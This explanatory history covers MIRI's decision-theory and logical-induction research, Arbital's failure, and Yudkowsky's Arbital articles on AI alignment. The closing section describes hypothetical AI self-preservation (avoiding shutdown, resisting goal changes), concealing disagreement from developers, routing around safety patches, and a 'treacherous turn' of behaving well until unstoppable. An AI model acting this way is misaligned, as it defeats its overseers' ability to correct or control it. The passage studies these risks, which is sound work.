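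Fallenstein then used the language to test how good "modal UDT", the version of updateless decision theory written in it, was. A decision problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. The first result was negative, showing that for any decision theory the language can express, there is a fair problem on which it does badly while some other theory does well. The problem computes what the theory would choose and rewards a different choice. A LessWrong user called drnickbone had made this argument in words, and Fallenstein turned it into a theorem.

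A later positive result showed that for every fair problem, some set of true axioms lets modal UDT get the best possible outcome. Christiano commented that a stronger result should hold, and Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory on a fair problem if its axioms let it prove what the rival would choose and what outcome the rival would get.

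Patrick LaVictoire found that these theorems fail on quite simple problems if the payoff depends on what someone can prove about the agent's action, rather than on the action alone. This is a serious restriction because prediction was the reason for having an updateless theory.

The forum was at its most productive in this period. Slepnev supplied a model, and Fallenstein, Christiano and LaVictoire extended it or found its limits, mostly in public once the forum had opened. Little of this work was turned into papers. MIRI said in 2016 that one or two papers were in progress, and listed Fallenstein's results among its unpublished work. Andrew Critch, who joined MIRI's staff in September 2015, wrote the paper that did come out of its decision theory work that year. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources and used it to show that many realistic programs, given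 each other's code, can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares were developing functional decision theory, a modified form of updateless decision theory.

### The proof-length conjecture

MIRI concluded from this work that the lack of logical counterfactuals was a serious weakness of proof-based decision theory. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if an agent had done something that its own code rules out. It is a mathematical fact that the agent in the example takes the $5, so "if it had taken the $10" describes a logically impossible world. People still firmly believe that the agent would have had $10 in that world. A theory of logical counterfactuals would explain why $10 is the right answer and $0 is wrong, although PA proves both.

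Scott Garrabrant proposed an answer at a MIRI workshop in May 2015 and then posted it on the forum. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "P implies Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "P implies not Q", then Q is a legitimate consequence of supposing P. This works for the two notes because a proof that taking the $10 yields $10 needs only the rules of the game, while a proof that it yields nothing is longer, since it must first establish that the agent will not take the $10.

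The people at the workshop expected to refute the conjecture quickly and could not, so they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant deliberately left three of its terms undefined, including "much shorter" and "legitimate". If he had chosen a particular proof system, for instance, someone could have found a counterexample that depended only on a peculiarity of that system.

Sam Eisenstat posted a counterexample in the comments. Fallenstein questioned one step, which Eisenstat filled in, and several people urged Eisenstat to write it up. The simplified version, Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has an agent with two actions. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent looks for a proof in PA that action 1 yields 10, and takes action 1 if it finds one and action 2 otherwise.

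Mathematicians generally agree that PA is consistent, so action 1 would have paid 10. PA cannot prove its own consistency, however, as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows. The agent finds no proof and takes action 2. But PA does prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA must be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0.
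2. Since the agent took action 1, its search succeeded. So PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
3. PA can also verify that the search succeeded, and so proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. Together these give a proof in PA that the agent gets 10, which it can do only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, a system like PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. This contradicts the first step, so the supposition was false.

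PA has no proof that the agent would get anything other than 0, so the proof that it gets 0 is shorter by any standard. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

One could accept this conclusion by saying, as Eisenstat had considered doing, that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows, and that a reasoner limited to PA does not know that PA is consistent. But then one would expect PA to imply nothing about action 1. It was much stranger for PA to imply that the agent controls whether arithmetic is consistent.

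Eisenstat thought the mistake was in the second step, where the argument goes from the action back to its cause. When people ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, they hold the past fixed and change only what follows. In the statistical theory of causation, one does this by cutting the links between an event and its causes, but nobody knew how to make the same cut in a mathematical proof.

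LaVictoire revived the conjecture after talking to Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. In *proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited*, he turned the comparison of proofs into a number between 0 and 1. Let d(Q) be the length of the shortest proof of Q from a given set of axioms. The value of Q is d(not Q) / (d(not Q) + d(Q)). If the shortest proof of Q has 100 lines and the shortest proof of its negation has 900, the value of Q is 0.9. The value may still be informative when the axioms contradict each other, as they do when they include a false statement about what the agent does, as long as the contradiction takes a long time to find. LaVictoire compared this to how mathematicians can say a fair amount about a world in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false but very little about one in which 1 + 1 = 3.

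He also added the consistency of PA to the axioms, which dealt with Eisenstat's example. Given that PA is consistent and the agent takes action 1, the payoff of 10 follows immediately from the rules. A proof that the payoff is 0 has to use Gödel's theorem, so it is longer.

Eisenstat answered with a second counterexample. Let X be a mathematical statement with no short proof or disproof. Action *a* yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action *b* yields 5. The agent takes *a* only if it finds a short proof that *a* yields 10. It finds none and takes *b*. Now suppose that it takes *a*, and assume that whatever PA proves is true. Then there must be a short proof that *a* yields 10, so *a* does yield 10. This argument is short and works even when X is false, in which case *a* would really have yielded 0.

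Strictly, this refuted a stronger form of the conjecture, which assumes that PA proves only truths, not just that PA is consistent. LaVictoire still added a note to the post saying that the conjecture had failed. One reader at first found it quite natural to infer that *a* yields 10, then noticed that this inference also involved reasoning backwards from the action, but still considered the conjecture the "current best candidate" for an objective theory. MIRI listed both versions as refuted, and by 2016 it had largely given up on proof length.

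No paper came out of this episode. The conjecture and its revision both began at workshops, and posts on the forum refuted them. The refutations saved effort, and later researchers also learned from Eisenstat's diagnosis of backward reasoning what a better theory would have to avoid. Some of them kept working with proof length, and a later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, combined it with MIRI's next major result.

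### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

That result was about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In late 2015 and early 2016, MIRI's researchers found that the problem had two parts. The first is that a good reasoner should respect known logical relationships. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should sum to no more than 1, even if the reasoner has no idea what the computation will output. The second is that it should notice patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it should expect 8 to occur as often as 3, although nobody has proved this.

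Garrabrant and colleagues developed a different algorithm for each part and described them in papers in 2016. Combining the algorithms seemed impossible, because whatever solved one part appeared to rule out solving the other. Members had posted related attempts on the forum, including work on Abram Demski's proposed method for assigning probabilities to statements. MIRI nevertheless credits the division into two parts to its own research team, which Garrabrant joined full-time in December 2015 after meeting MIRI through its workshops.

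Later in 2016 Garrabrant showed that one algorithm could do both, by satisfying what he called the logical induction criterion. The criterion is modeled on financial markets, with shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Traders are programs that buy and sell based on past prices. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no trader that runs efficiently can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum.

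Both parts of the problem follow from this:

- Suppose the price of "the computation outputs 3" stays at 70 cents and the price of "the computation outputs 7" stays at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will have to pay out at most $1, because the statements cannot both be true. If the market kept making errors of this kind, the trader could repeat the trade for ever.
- Suppose the market keeps pricing "the next digit of pi is 8" at 30 cents. A trader who sells these shares will pay out $1 on about one digit in ten, and so will gain about 20 cents a share on average. By waiting for earlier bets to pay off before making new ones, the trader can keep its risk limited.

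A reasoner whose prices offer no such opportunities must eventually respect logical relationships and notice every pattern that an efficient program can exploit. Garrabrant's algorithm achieves this by simulating more and more possible traders and setting each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as one did for reflective oracles. Critch called the result "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics".

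Logical induction also helped with self-trust. The Löbian obstacle arises for agents that require proof, but a logical inductor uses probabilities, so it can hold reasonable beliefs about its own present and future beliefs without paradox. MIRI (2017) had planned to work less on self-trust in 2016 because it expected little progress without new tools, and was surprised by how many of the open problems logical induction solved. MIRI called the framework possibly its most significant technical result so far, though outside reviewers had been quite critical of several of its earlier papers.

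Logical induction's guarantee applies only in the long run, so its prices may be badly wrong for a very long time, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory describes what good reasoning under limited resources would look like, much as Shannon's perfect chess player described good chess.

The forum played a small part in the discovery of logical induction, compared with its part in the work on decision theory. It mattered more afterwards, when researchers tried to apply logical induction to older problems. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen developed ideas, partly Garrabrant's, for an agent that learns the consequences of its actions from the record of earlier, similar agents instead of by proving things about itself. MIRI's researchers had less time for such experiments than they wanted in 2016, because they spent much of the second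 half of the year writing papers and proposals. Soares later counted this among MIRI's main mistakes of the year, although MIRI still had a backlog of results to write up.

### Optimal estimators

Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, took a different approach to logical uncertainty and developed much of it in posts on the forum. The approach draws on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Many questions have definite answers that no fast program can find, and Kosoy asked what a fast program's best possible guess would be.

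An optimal estimator is defined for a type of question and a way of drawing examples of it at random. A fast program estimates the answer to each example and is scored by its average squared error. The program is optimal if no other fast program scores noticeably better as the examples get larger. Kosoy showed that such estimates keep many of the properties of ordinary probabilities, so one can reason with them in familiar ways even though the true answers are too hard to compute.

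Garrabrant's criterion is whether anyone could keep profiting from a single reasoner's errors over time, while Kosoy's is the reasoner's average error over many random examples of similar difficulty. Kosoy's is closer to how computer scientists usually measure approximation, and it requires someone to specify how the examples arise.

When MIRI reviewed its 2015 research, Kosoy had not yet formally published any of this work, and MIRI referred readers to the forum. The paper, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, followed in 2016. MIRI named it and logical induction as its two main results on logical uncertainty that year.

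## What did Arbital try to build, and why did it fail?

Posts on the IAFF could be short because members already knew why MIRI wanted the results. Arbital's founders wanted to give everyone that kind of background on every subject, at whatever level a reader could follow. After that, they hoped to make the site the place where people settled arguments. The for-profit company lasted three years and failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted to write for the site.

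### The plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea for Arbital to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked up earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that practically all of them were dead, and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015, after failing to think of a better start-up. He reasoned that Yudkowsky's record made the project worth trying, and that at worst he would make a useful tool for one person. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. Yudkowsky originally called it Zanaduu, a play on "doomed" and on Xanadu, a hypertext project from the 1960s that remained unfinished for decades.

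Most of this history comes from Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), which Yudkowsky and the two other core members of the team reviewed before he posted it. Andreev warns that some of his dates are approximate. By his account he understood the whole plan only around the summer of 2015. It had five parts, to be tackled in roughly this order:

- Explanations: a better Wikipedia, with a page for each concept and a sequence of pages to suit each reader.
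- Debate: blogs and comments, with all the discussion of a question in one place.
- Notifications: alerts that tell readers about new replies and articles, and tell writers about comments and proposed edits.
- Ratings: a way of finding the best pages and comments that people could not easily game. Andreev thought a good enough system could replace Yelp, the site for reviewing local businesses.
- Karma: scores for users, which would affect what each of them could do on the site.

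In *Solving online explanations* (2016), Arbital's first public announcement, Yudkowsky argued that Wikipedia is good for looking up facts, such as the population of Melbourne, but badly suited to teaching. An explanation that works for a programmer will lose a high school student who is good at maths, and one written for that student will bore a mathematician. Wikipedia could add more versions of each page, but people find its pages by searching for the obvious name, so extra versions would make the site harder to use.

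He also wanted people to be able to look up the state of a debate, and who believed what, just as they now look up Melbourne's population instead of arguing about it. Andreev's example, in *Fixing online discussion* (2016), was whether vitamin D3 is a better supplement than vitamin D2. He wanted everyone on Earth to have to argue about that only once.

Andreev expected karma to keep quality high. Stack Exchange already used votes, but he objected that most of them come from the people with the lowest standards, and that every vote counts the same. Arbital would give experts more influence in their own fields. Almost none of this existed when he wrote, and the team never built most of it.

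### Reading paths

The team did build software for explanations, and it worked reasonably well. The basic unit in Arbital's system was the requisite, a page that stands for something a reader might know. Other pages could teach a requisite or require it. For each reader, the site recorded whether a requisite was known, not known or wanted, and everything started as not known. Arbital's help pages explain how the software then put together a reading path:

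1. List the requisites the reader wants to learn.
2. Remove the ones the reader already knows.
3. For each of the others, choose a page that teaches it. If two pages are otherwise equally good, prefer the one that requires less.
4. Repeat from step 2 for everything those pages require.
5. Put the pages in order, so that each requisite comes before any page that depends on it.

Arbital's showpiece was a guide to Bayes' rule, the rule for how much new evidence should change a belief. *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* uses the example of a medical test in which a tongue depressor turns black. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick. The depressor turns black for 18 of the sick patients and 24 of the 80 healthy ones, so only 18 of the 42 patients with a black result, or 43%, are sick.

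Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide opened with a question about which of four descriptions fitted the reader best. The software used the answer to record whether the reader wanted to learn about two topics, the rule's various mathematical forms and its wider implications.

| What the reader asked for | Wants the forms | Wants the implications | What the reader got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic understanding | No | No | 3 pages |
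| The basics, fast, with algebra | Yes | No | 1 condensed page |
| The basics, and why the rule matters | No | Yes | 8 pages |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | 12 pages |

The eight-page path included all three pages of the shortest one, and the twelve-page path included all eight, so the same twelve pages served three kinds of reader. The fast option was more of an improvisation, since the guide recorded readers who wanted speed as wanting the forms without the implications. Readers who had chosen badly could switch paths partway by clicking "Say what?" or "Go faster".

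A page could also have alternative versions, called lenses, which appeared as tabs. *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) gave the example of derivatives in calculus. The main page would use limits and formal notation, and a lens would explain the same idea with tangents and many pictures. Hovering over a link showed a summary of the linked page, so readers who had forgotten a term did not have to leave the one they were reading.

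Readers liked the guide. In a survey reported in Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn* (2016), 77% wanted to learn other subjects in a similar way, and 90% said they would definitely or probably send the guide to a friend. Only 62% said they had understood Arbital's core features. The survey came at the end of the guide, so it missed anyone who had given up.

Outsiders also had good things to say about Arbital. The blog post *Back to Basics* (2018) praised the way its new guide adjusted to the reader's experience. The blogger had looked up Yudkowsky's older introduction for a friend and found a notice there sending readers to Arbital. Another post, *Examples first* (2017), complained about the project but welcomed any attempt to explain mathematics better online. Andreev could not tell whether people were responding to Arbital's format or just to Yudkowsky's writing.

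### From alignment to mathematics to debate

Arbital's first subject was AI alignment. Arbital's *Now I am become Life, the protector of worlds* (2015) announced a test version that December, mostly for researchers at places like MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and said the site's features were about 20% complete. Andreev was excited that people other than Yudkowsky would finally use it, but many months passed before MIRI's other researchers slowly began using it. He later thought he could have pushed to move the IAFF onto Arbital, because the forum's members were easy to reach.

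Yudkowsky kept writing alignment articles on Arbital, but the team worried that a site about AI safety written mostly by him would never be widely respected, so in 2016 they made mathematics the main subject. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April. The team held a writing party, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a guide to logarithms, and Eric Bruylant, who had worked with Wikipedia's community, helped build a small community of writers on Slack. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regulars who wrote a few pages a week. It had between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom came through the notice on Yudkowsky's old guide.

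In August 2016 Arbital raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. The founders expected to make a lot of money eventually, but Andreev later admitted that what they were building was too far from producing any income. By the time the money arrived, the team could see that things were not going well. Yudkowsky had been deciding which features to build and how. Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar took over those decisions, and after deliberating for about a month they gave up on explanations and moved straight to debate.

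In late 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the rationality training organisation that MIRI had spun out, wrote that LessWrong's decline had left its community without a single place for conversation. This gave Arbital's team a reason to think people wanted what they were building. In *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016), Andreev and Bruylant proposed Arbital as that place. They had Salamon and Yudkowsky as advisers and enough money for at least a year. Their best guess was that LessWrong would at some point become an archive and Arbital its "official replacement", but another Arbital announcement said that replacing LessWrong was not "an explicit goal".

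The new design relied on claims, which were pages that each contained one proposition. Users voted on a claim by giving a probability or marking how far they agreed. Bloggers could use the same claim in many posts, and everyone could see where people agreed and disagreed. The team had ruled out a more obvious design, a branching tree of arguments and rebuttals, because such trees are hard to read and maintain.

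Claims suited forecasts well. Arbital posted most of Scott Alexander's 105 predictions for 2017, including one on whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria, so that readers could vote on them. It promised to email voters at the end of the year about how they had done. Vaguer subjects were harder to turn into claims. One user tried to write an unambiguous version of the claim that claims are much more useful when they are unambiguous, and admitted to not having done very well.

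Andreev considered claims moderately successful. But at the beginning of 2017 he burned out and spent a month playing video games. When he came back, he no longer believed people would put serious effort into better debates. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the existing plan, and eventually left. Andreev continued alone with Arbital 2.0, a blogging platform he described as "Tumblr for mathematicians". He emailed more than a hundred mathematics bloggers and got a good number of enthusiastic replies, but from that summer he found it very hard to work. By early 2018 he was closing the company and handing the software to MIRI. The articles moved to LessWrong in 2025, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes.

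By then Andreev had changed his mind about the decision to switch from alignment to mathematics. AI safety had become respectable enough that a site about it no longer needed other subjects to seem credible. If he worked in this area again, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety.

### Too few writers

Andreev thought Arbital failed because people wanted to read good explanations and debates but not to write them. In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), he told LessWrong's readers that people were always enthusiastic when he described the site, and that he only later realised they were imagining someone else writing all the content. He did not blame them, since he was unwilling to write it himself. He thought a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write. A reader suggested paying for explanations, but the team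 had already considered this and decided it would not scale.

The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan's comment on *Arbital postmortem* is the most useful evidence, because Yuan was the kind of writer Arbital needed. The team asked Yuan for mathematical content in 2016, but Yuan made only a handful of minor edits. Yet Yuan found writing on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, "if anything too easy and addictive". There, the questioner chooses the topic and shows where the confusion lies, and an answer soon gets votes or thanks. On Arbital, Yuan would have had to choose a topic and guess who would read it, without knowing who was being helped or getting much credit.

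Arbital's modular design made this worse. The interchangeable pages were convenient for readers of the Bayes guide, but they were a large part of what put Yuan off writing. If Yuan wrote only a few pages of a sequence, they would depend on other people's pages, which Yuan had not checked, and would have to fit the way those pages presented the subject. If Yuan wrote the whole sequence, Yuan would have to keep all the earlier pages in mind while writing each new one for several kinds of imaginary reader. Yuan would have felt quite differently about explaining logarithms to one specific person at a time.

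Wikipedia also relies on unpaid people writing for strangers, with even less personal credit, so by this reasoning it should have failed too. Readers of the post-mortem noticed this and suggested several reasons why it succeeded. Wikipedia started early, when there were fewer other places to write, and could draw on people who already used wikis. Andreev thought its pages were easier to start, and that seeing mistakes provokes people to correct them. One early contributor remembered mostly wanting to promote video games, when the site was much less strict about citations.

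Jan, the seventh registered user of Czech Wikipedia and one of the people who built its community, thought the others were missing the main point. Jan said a dedicated group wrote Wikipedia, and called the idea that random visitors wrote it "complete nonsense". In Jan's view, members of this group stay because other committed people respond to their work and because good editing earns them standing, official roles and influence over what the public reads. Much of Jan's early work was translating documents about community norms and setting up ways to resolve disputes, and Jan saw almost no thought given to such things in Andreev's account. Andreev broadly agreed, but replied that Bruylant had done some of this work part-time.

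Jan's account is better at explaining why Wikipedia's editors stay than why the first ones came. The kind of writing probably matters more in attracting the first editors. A two-sentence encyclopedia entry on a village is somewhat useful by itself, while a page in the middle of an Arbital path is not much use until someone has written the pages around it. However, one reader objected that explaining something from first principles can be easier than finding all the citations Wikipedia requires.

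Citations have the advantage that two strangers can check a source without trusting each other's judgement. Arbital's *Learning from Wikipedia* rejected Wikipedia's policy of "Verifiability, not truth", welcomed original research, and proposed that experts with enough karma should help settle disputes. The karma system for this did not exist yet, so in mathematics the site relied on reviewers to check new pages and edits.

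### Closed doors

Several LessWrong readers thought that Arbital had turned away writers it needed. In early 2016, only people it had invited could comment or edit. Arbital's *Easier, better, faster, brighter* (2016), posted in January, set a target of opening the site to everyone by the end of March. By March, Arbital had moved the date to the end of April, and in December the discussion platform was still in a closed beta, admitting a few people at a time.

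Even in March 2017, readers could not comment on a post directly. They had to click a button marked "Propose comment", and the post's author then had to approve what they wrote. Andreev said the team had worried about trolls too early. One reader responded to an Arbital post on Facebook instead, because Facebook had a comment box. This reader had been involved in Citizendium, a failed competitor to Wikipedia, and thought that openness to contributors was the key difference between Citizendium and Wikipedia. Some Arbital pages also took up to 30 seconds to load.

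The team also didn't advertise much to the people most likely to be interested. One reader searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside the LessWrong wiki, though another remembered posting one. A third said Yudkowsky could have multiplied his readership by sharing his best Arbital essays on Facebook once a month, and guessed that he was holding off until the product was finished.

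Restricted access does not explain the failure with mathematics very well. By mid-2016 anyone could write a page and submit it to the mathematics section, according to Arbital's *To math explanations and beyond!*, and the team approached forums and individual writers. Yuan did not write even after a personal request. The restrictions probably hurt the debate platform more, since it needed a lot of people talking to each other. Andreev accepted that the team had likely made a mistake about openness, but thought the biggest problem was that they could not decide what users should do once they arrived.

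### A tool for one person

Andreev had taken some comfort from the start-up investor Paul Graham's advice that it is fine to build a product for a single user at first. The advice applies only if that user uses the product heavily and is fairly typical of the users who will come later. Yudkowsky was not typical, because very few people write explanations as long and complicated as his. Andreev thought the closest group was probably college textbook writers.

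It is less clear whether Yudkowsky used the product enough. In 2017 Andreev said that Yudkowsky was using practically all the features he had asked for. A year later Andreev complained about time spent on features that nobody, including Yudkowsky, used.

Arbital's team built many features. They made a question-and-answer system, but had no users to ask questions, and let groups have private versions of the site. Andreev thought they spent far too long adjusting the requisites to make about 30 pages work in just the right way. Arbital's index of help pages lists about twenty tags for marking a page that needs more work, which is more than the number of regular writers. *Creating a /learn/ link* (Andreev, 2016) explained how authors could control a reading path by adding symbols to its web address. One of these was the dollar sign, which the software also treated as the start of a formula,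 so the instructions themselves were garbled.

Greg Schwartz, a designer who worked on the site in late 2015, often urged Andreev to simplify it and drop features. Andreev came to think Schwartz had been right about the underlying problem, though he also said the finished site was good largely because of all its features. With more writers, the team would have learned which features to keep. Instead, it had only Yudkowsky's requests and its own guesses to go on.

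The team's decision-making slowed the work further. Yudkowsky was officially only an adviser, but until August 2016 the others often had to wait for him, because he was not in the office every day and they could not predict what he would want next. When they took over, nobody replaced him in charge of the product. All three discussed every decision down to the smallest details, and the work slowed again. This does not explain why the project was failing in the first place, since Arbital had already run short of writers while Yudkowsky was in charge of the design.

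### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky disputes that Arbital tested whether people would write. In the comments on *Arbital postmortem*, he said his design had included incentives for writers from the start, but the project ran out of time before anyone built them. He had never predicted that the versions the team built would attract many users, and had told the team so. Andreev estimated that the team had built about 15% of the full design, slightly less than the 20% Arbital's blog had reported in December 2015.

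From the beginning, Andreev had wanted to release something small and learn from the people who used it. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought users could not give meaningful feedback on a product they had not seen, and he said he could bring in users as soon as it was ready. Readers with start-up experience mostly sided with Andreev. One suggested that the team could have tested its main assumption before writing any code, by asking people to write explanations, and could have built the Bayes guide by hand as an ordinary website in about a week. Andreev wished he had drawn detailed pictures of the screens and shown them to potential users, which he thought would have taken a month or two.

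As Yudkowsky says, nobody has tried his full design, but it is hard to see how anyone else could. He described it in 55 pages in 2015, yet someone who had worked at Arbital said that his notes and several long conversations with him were not enough to stop people from proposing ideas he thought were very bad. Another reader doubted that lack of time was the real obstacle, since the team had found time to change direction and build something else.

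He did not explain in the comments how the incentives would have worked. The published plans mostly describe karma, with more influence for experts. This might have given someone like Yuan the missing credit, but Yuan would still have had no particular person to write for and would have had to keep the rest of the sequence in mind.

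## What did Yudkowsky's alignment articles on Arbital argue?

Yudkowsky, one of Arbital's few regular authors, wrote a long series of articles on AI alignment there between 2015 and 2017. Each explains one idea and links to the rest, and together they make a single argument. A highly capable AI could have almost any goal, and whatever the goal, it would usually have reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. People cannot write down everything they value, so the goal they give it will probably contain mistakes, and a powerful search for the best way to achieve that goal will tend to find them. Patching the mistakes one by one will not work, and tests on a weaker version of the system may not reveal them. Yudkowsky concluded that developers should start with systems that attempt less and accept correction, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such a system.

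Since their move to LessWrong, some of the articles appear under its name.

### What makes an agent advanced

In *Advanced agent properties*, Yudkowsky asks which abilities would create which safety problems, rather than strictly defining "advanced". His main example is an off-switch. A program will resist shutdown only if it knows that it runs on a computer, that the computer has a switch, and that it will achieve less of its goal if someone presses the switch. He calls this knowledge big-picture strategic awareness. The program must also choose its actions by working backwards from the result it wants, even when the steps involve very different subjects. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky thought the AI systems of the time were limited in the same way.

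Other thresholds depend on how the system compares with people. One is reached when people can no longer think of every option the system might consider. Someone from the 11th century who was shown the blueprint of a modern air conditioner might not recognise it as a way of cooling a room. Past this point, developers cannot check that a goal is safe by imagining everything the system might do to achieve it.

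### Any goal, similar means

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence does not determine goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports it with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and would still remember to eat in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent needs no strange defect or extra complexity, so building it involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

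Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent agent that wants to maximise paperclips would keep doing so, although many people expect it to notice that paperclips are pointless and choose something better. He compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can foresee that more people would die if he took it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become benevolent because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Nor would it be making a mistake about ethics, since it only needs to know how many paperclips each plan would produce, a factual question it can answer correctly without asking what is worth having.

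The thesis is fairly modest. It implies that people could build a benevolent AI, and that an AI built with the wrong goal will not become benevolent just by being clever. It does not predict which goals a particular training method is likely to produce. One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that the space of possible minds is so large that it contains almost any kind of mind. He admits that this argument is very generic, and it does not help predict what a laboratory will build.

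Different goals often call for similar means, an idea known as instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky took from earlier work by the researcher Steve Omohundro and by Bostrom. An agent needs matter and energy whether it makes paperclips or diamonds. Even an agent that only wants to keep a single button pressed could use a fortress around the button and a store of energy for repairs. If it is already 99.9% likely to succeed, another star's worth of energy might raise its chances to 99.99%.

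Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines convergence by dividing all possible strategies into those that have some feature, such as acquiring resources, and those that do not. The feature is convergent if the best strategy for most goals has it. Yudkowsky specifies "most goals" by imagining every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, keeping those that would work as practical ways of scoring outcomes, and asking whether at least 90% of them favour the feature. Nobody can carry out this count, so whether a feature is convergent remains a judgement.

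He also warns against several misreadings:

- The agent needs no separate drive to acquire resources. People buy plane tickets because they want to go somewhere, and nobody needs to enjoy buying tickets.
- A convergent strategy is not a rule the agent always follows. A chess program usually protects its pawns but will sacrifice one to win.
- It is not enough for a strategy to be better than doing nothing. A $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one.

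The third warning is against hoping that an AI would cooperate with people because trade is useful. An AI might well make more paperclips by trading than by doing nothing, and still make far fewer than it would by taking everything.

It follows that an AI that understood its position would by default avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goal and hide any disagreement with its developers. In 2016 Yudkowsky did not expect existing machine learning systems to behave this way, because he thought they were not nearly capable enough.

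### The cauldron and the patches

The first predicted failure is that the best-scoring solution tends to be an extreme one. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky recalls an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to train AI systems to make people smile. A powerful system could make the most smiling faces by making each one as small as possible, so it would fill the universe with smiley faces the size of molecules. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had noted the general reason, which is that maximising a score that depends on only some features of the world tends to push all the others to extremes. Here the score depends on the number of faces but not on their size.

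Yudkowsky's other example is a machine that someone asks to fill a cauldron, which takes about four buckets of water. He goes through several attempts to keep it from flooding the workshop:

1. If the machine's score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop.
2. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, and they flood the workshop.
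3. If four buckets earn full marks and more water earns nothing extra, the machine can still increase its chance of full marks from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.
4. If it accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, flooding the workshop is also acceptable. The machine may choose that plan if any part of its reasoning prefers extremes, for instance a part that suggests plans and tries to use as little disk space as possible.

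The second attempt illustrates what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy. When developers forbid the plan an AI ranks highest, it moves to the most similar plan still allowed. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI whose goal is human happiness at first tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that is not on their list. Later it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to do it, and running an advertising campaign. After each patch it behaves well for a while. By the time it considers altering human brains to produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer change its goal.

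The nearest unblocked strategy problem requires an agent that searches for ways to reach a goal, a world too complicated for anyone to list the alternatives, and developers who cannot define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses is too simple to have the problem, because someone who forbids a program to play in the centre can be sure that no other square is almost the centre. The post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is about whether an AI could see enough examples of patches to work out ones that nobody had mentioned, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. A commenter offered Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko as a real case, because it kept finding nearby strategies in a naval wargame after the rules changed.

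LessWrong's *Patch-resistant* traces most problems that resist patching to two sources. Some unwanted behaviour is useful for almost any goal, so it returns in a new form after each patch. In other cases the behaviour people want is too complicated to specify, so simple rules leave gaps.

In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky argues that testing an AI does not guarantee that developers will catch all these problems. An AI that is more capable or less restricted chooses from a different set of options, and he compares relying on earlier tests to sampling from one barrel, which gives no statistical guarantee about a different barrel. His argument answers what the academic John Danaher had called the "safety test objection" to predictions of catastrophe, which is that engineers can test an AI in a restricted environment and release only a friendly one.

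Yudkowsky describes two main ways good behaviour might not last. Let V stand for what people truly value, with zero as the value of never running the AI. In the first case, the plan that best serves the AI's goal among its early options has a positive V, and the AI expects this too. When it gains new options, the plan that best serves the same goal has a negative V. An AI with the goal of producing smiles might at first do useful work that makes people smile, and later use steel fingers to stretch their mouths. The second case is a "treacherous turn". The programmers expect a positive V, but the AI already expects the long-term result to be negative and behaves well only until nobody can stop it. According to LessWrong, researchers would now call the general problem misgeneralisation.

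### Goodhart's curse

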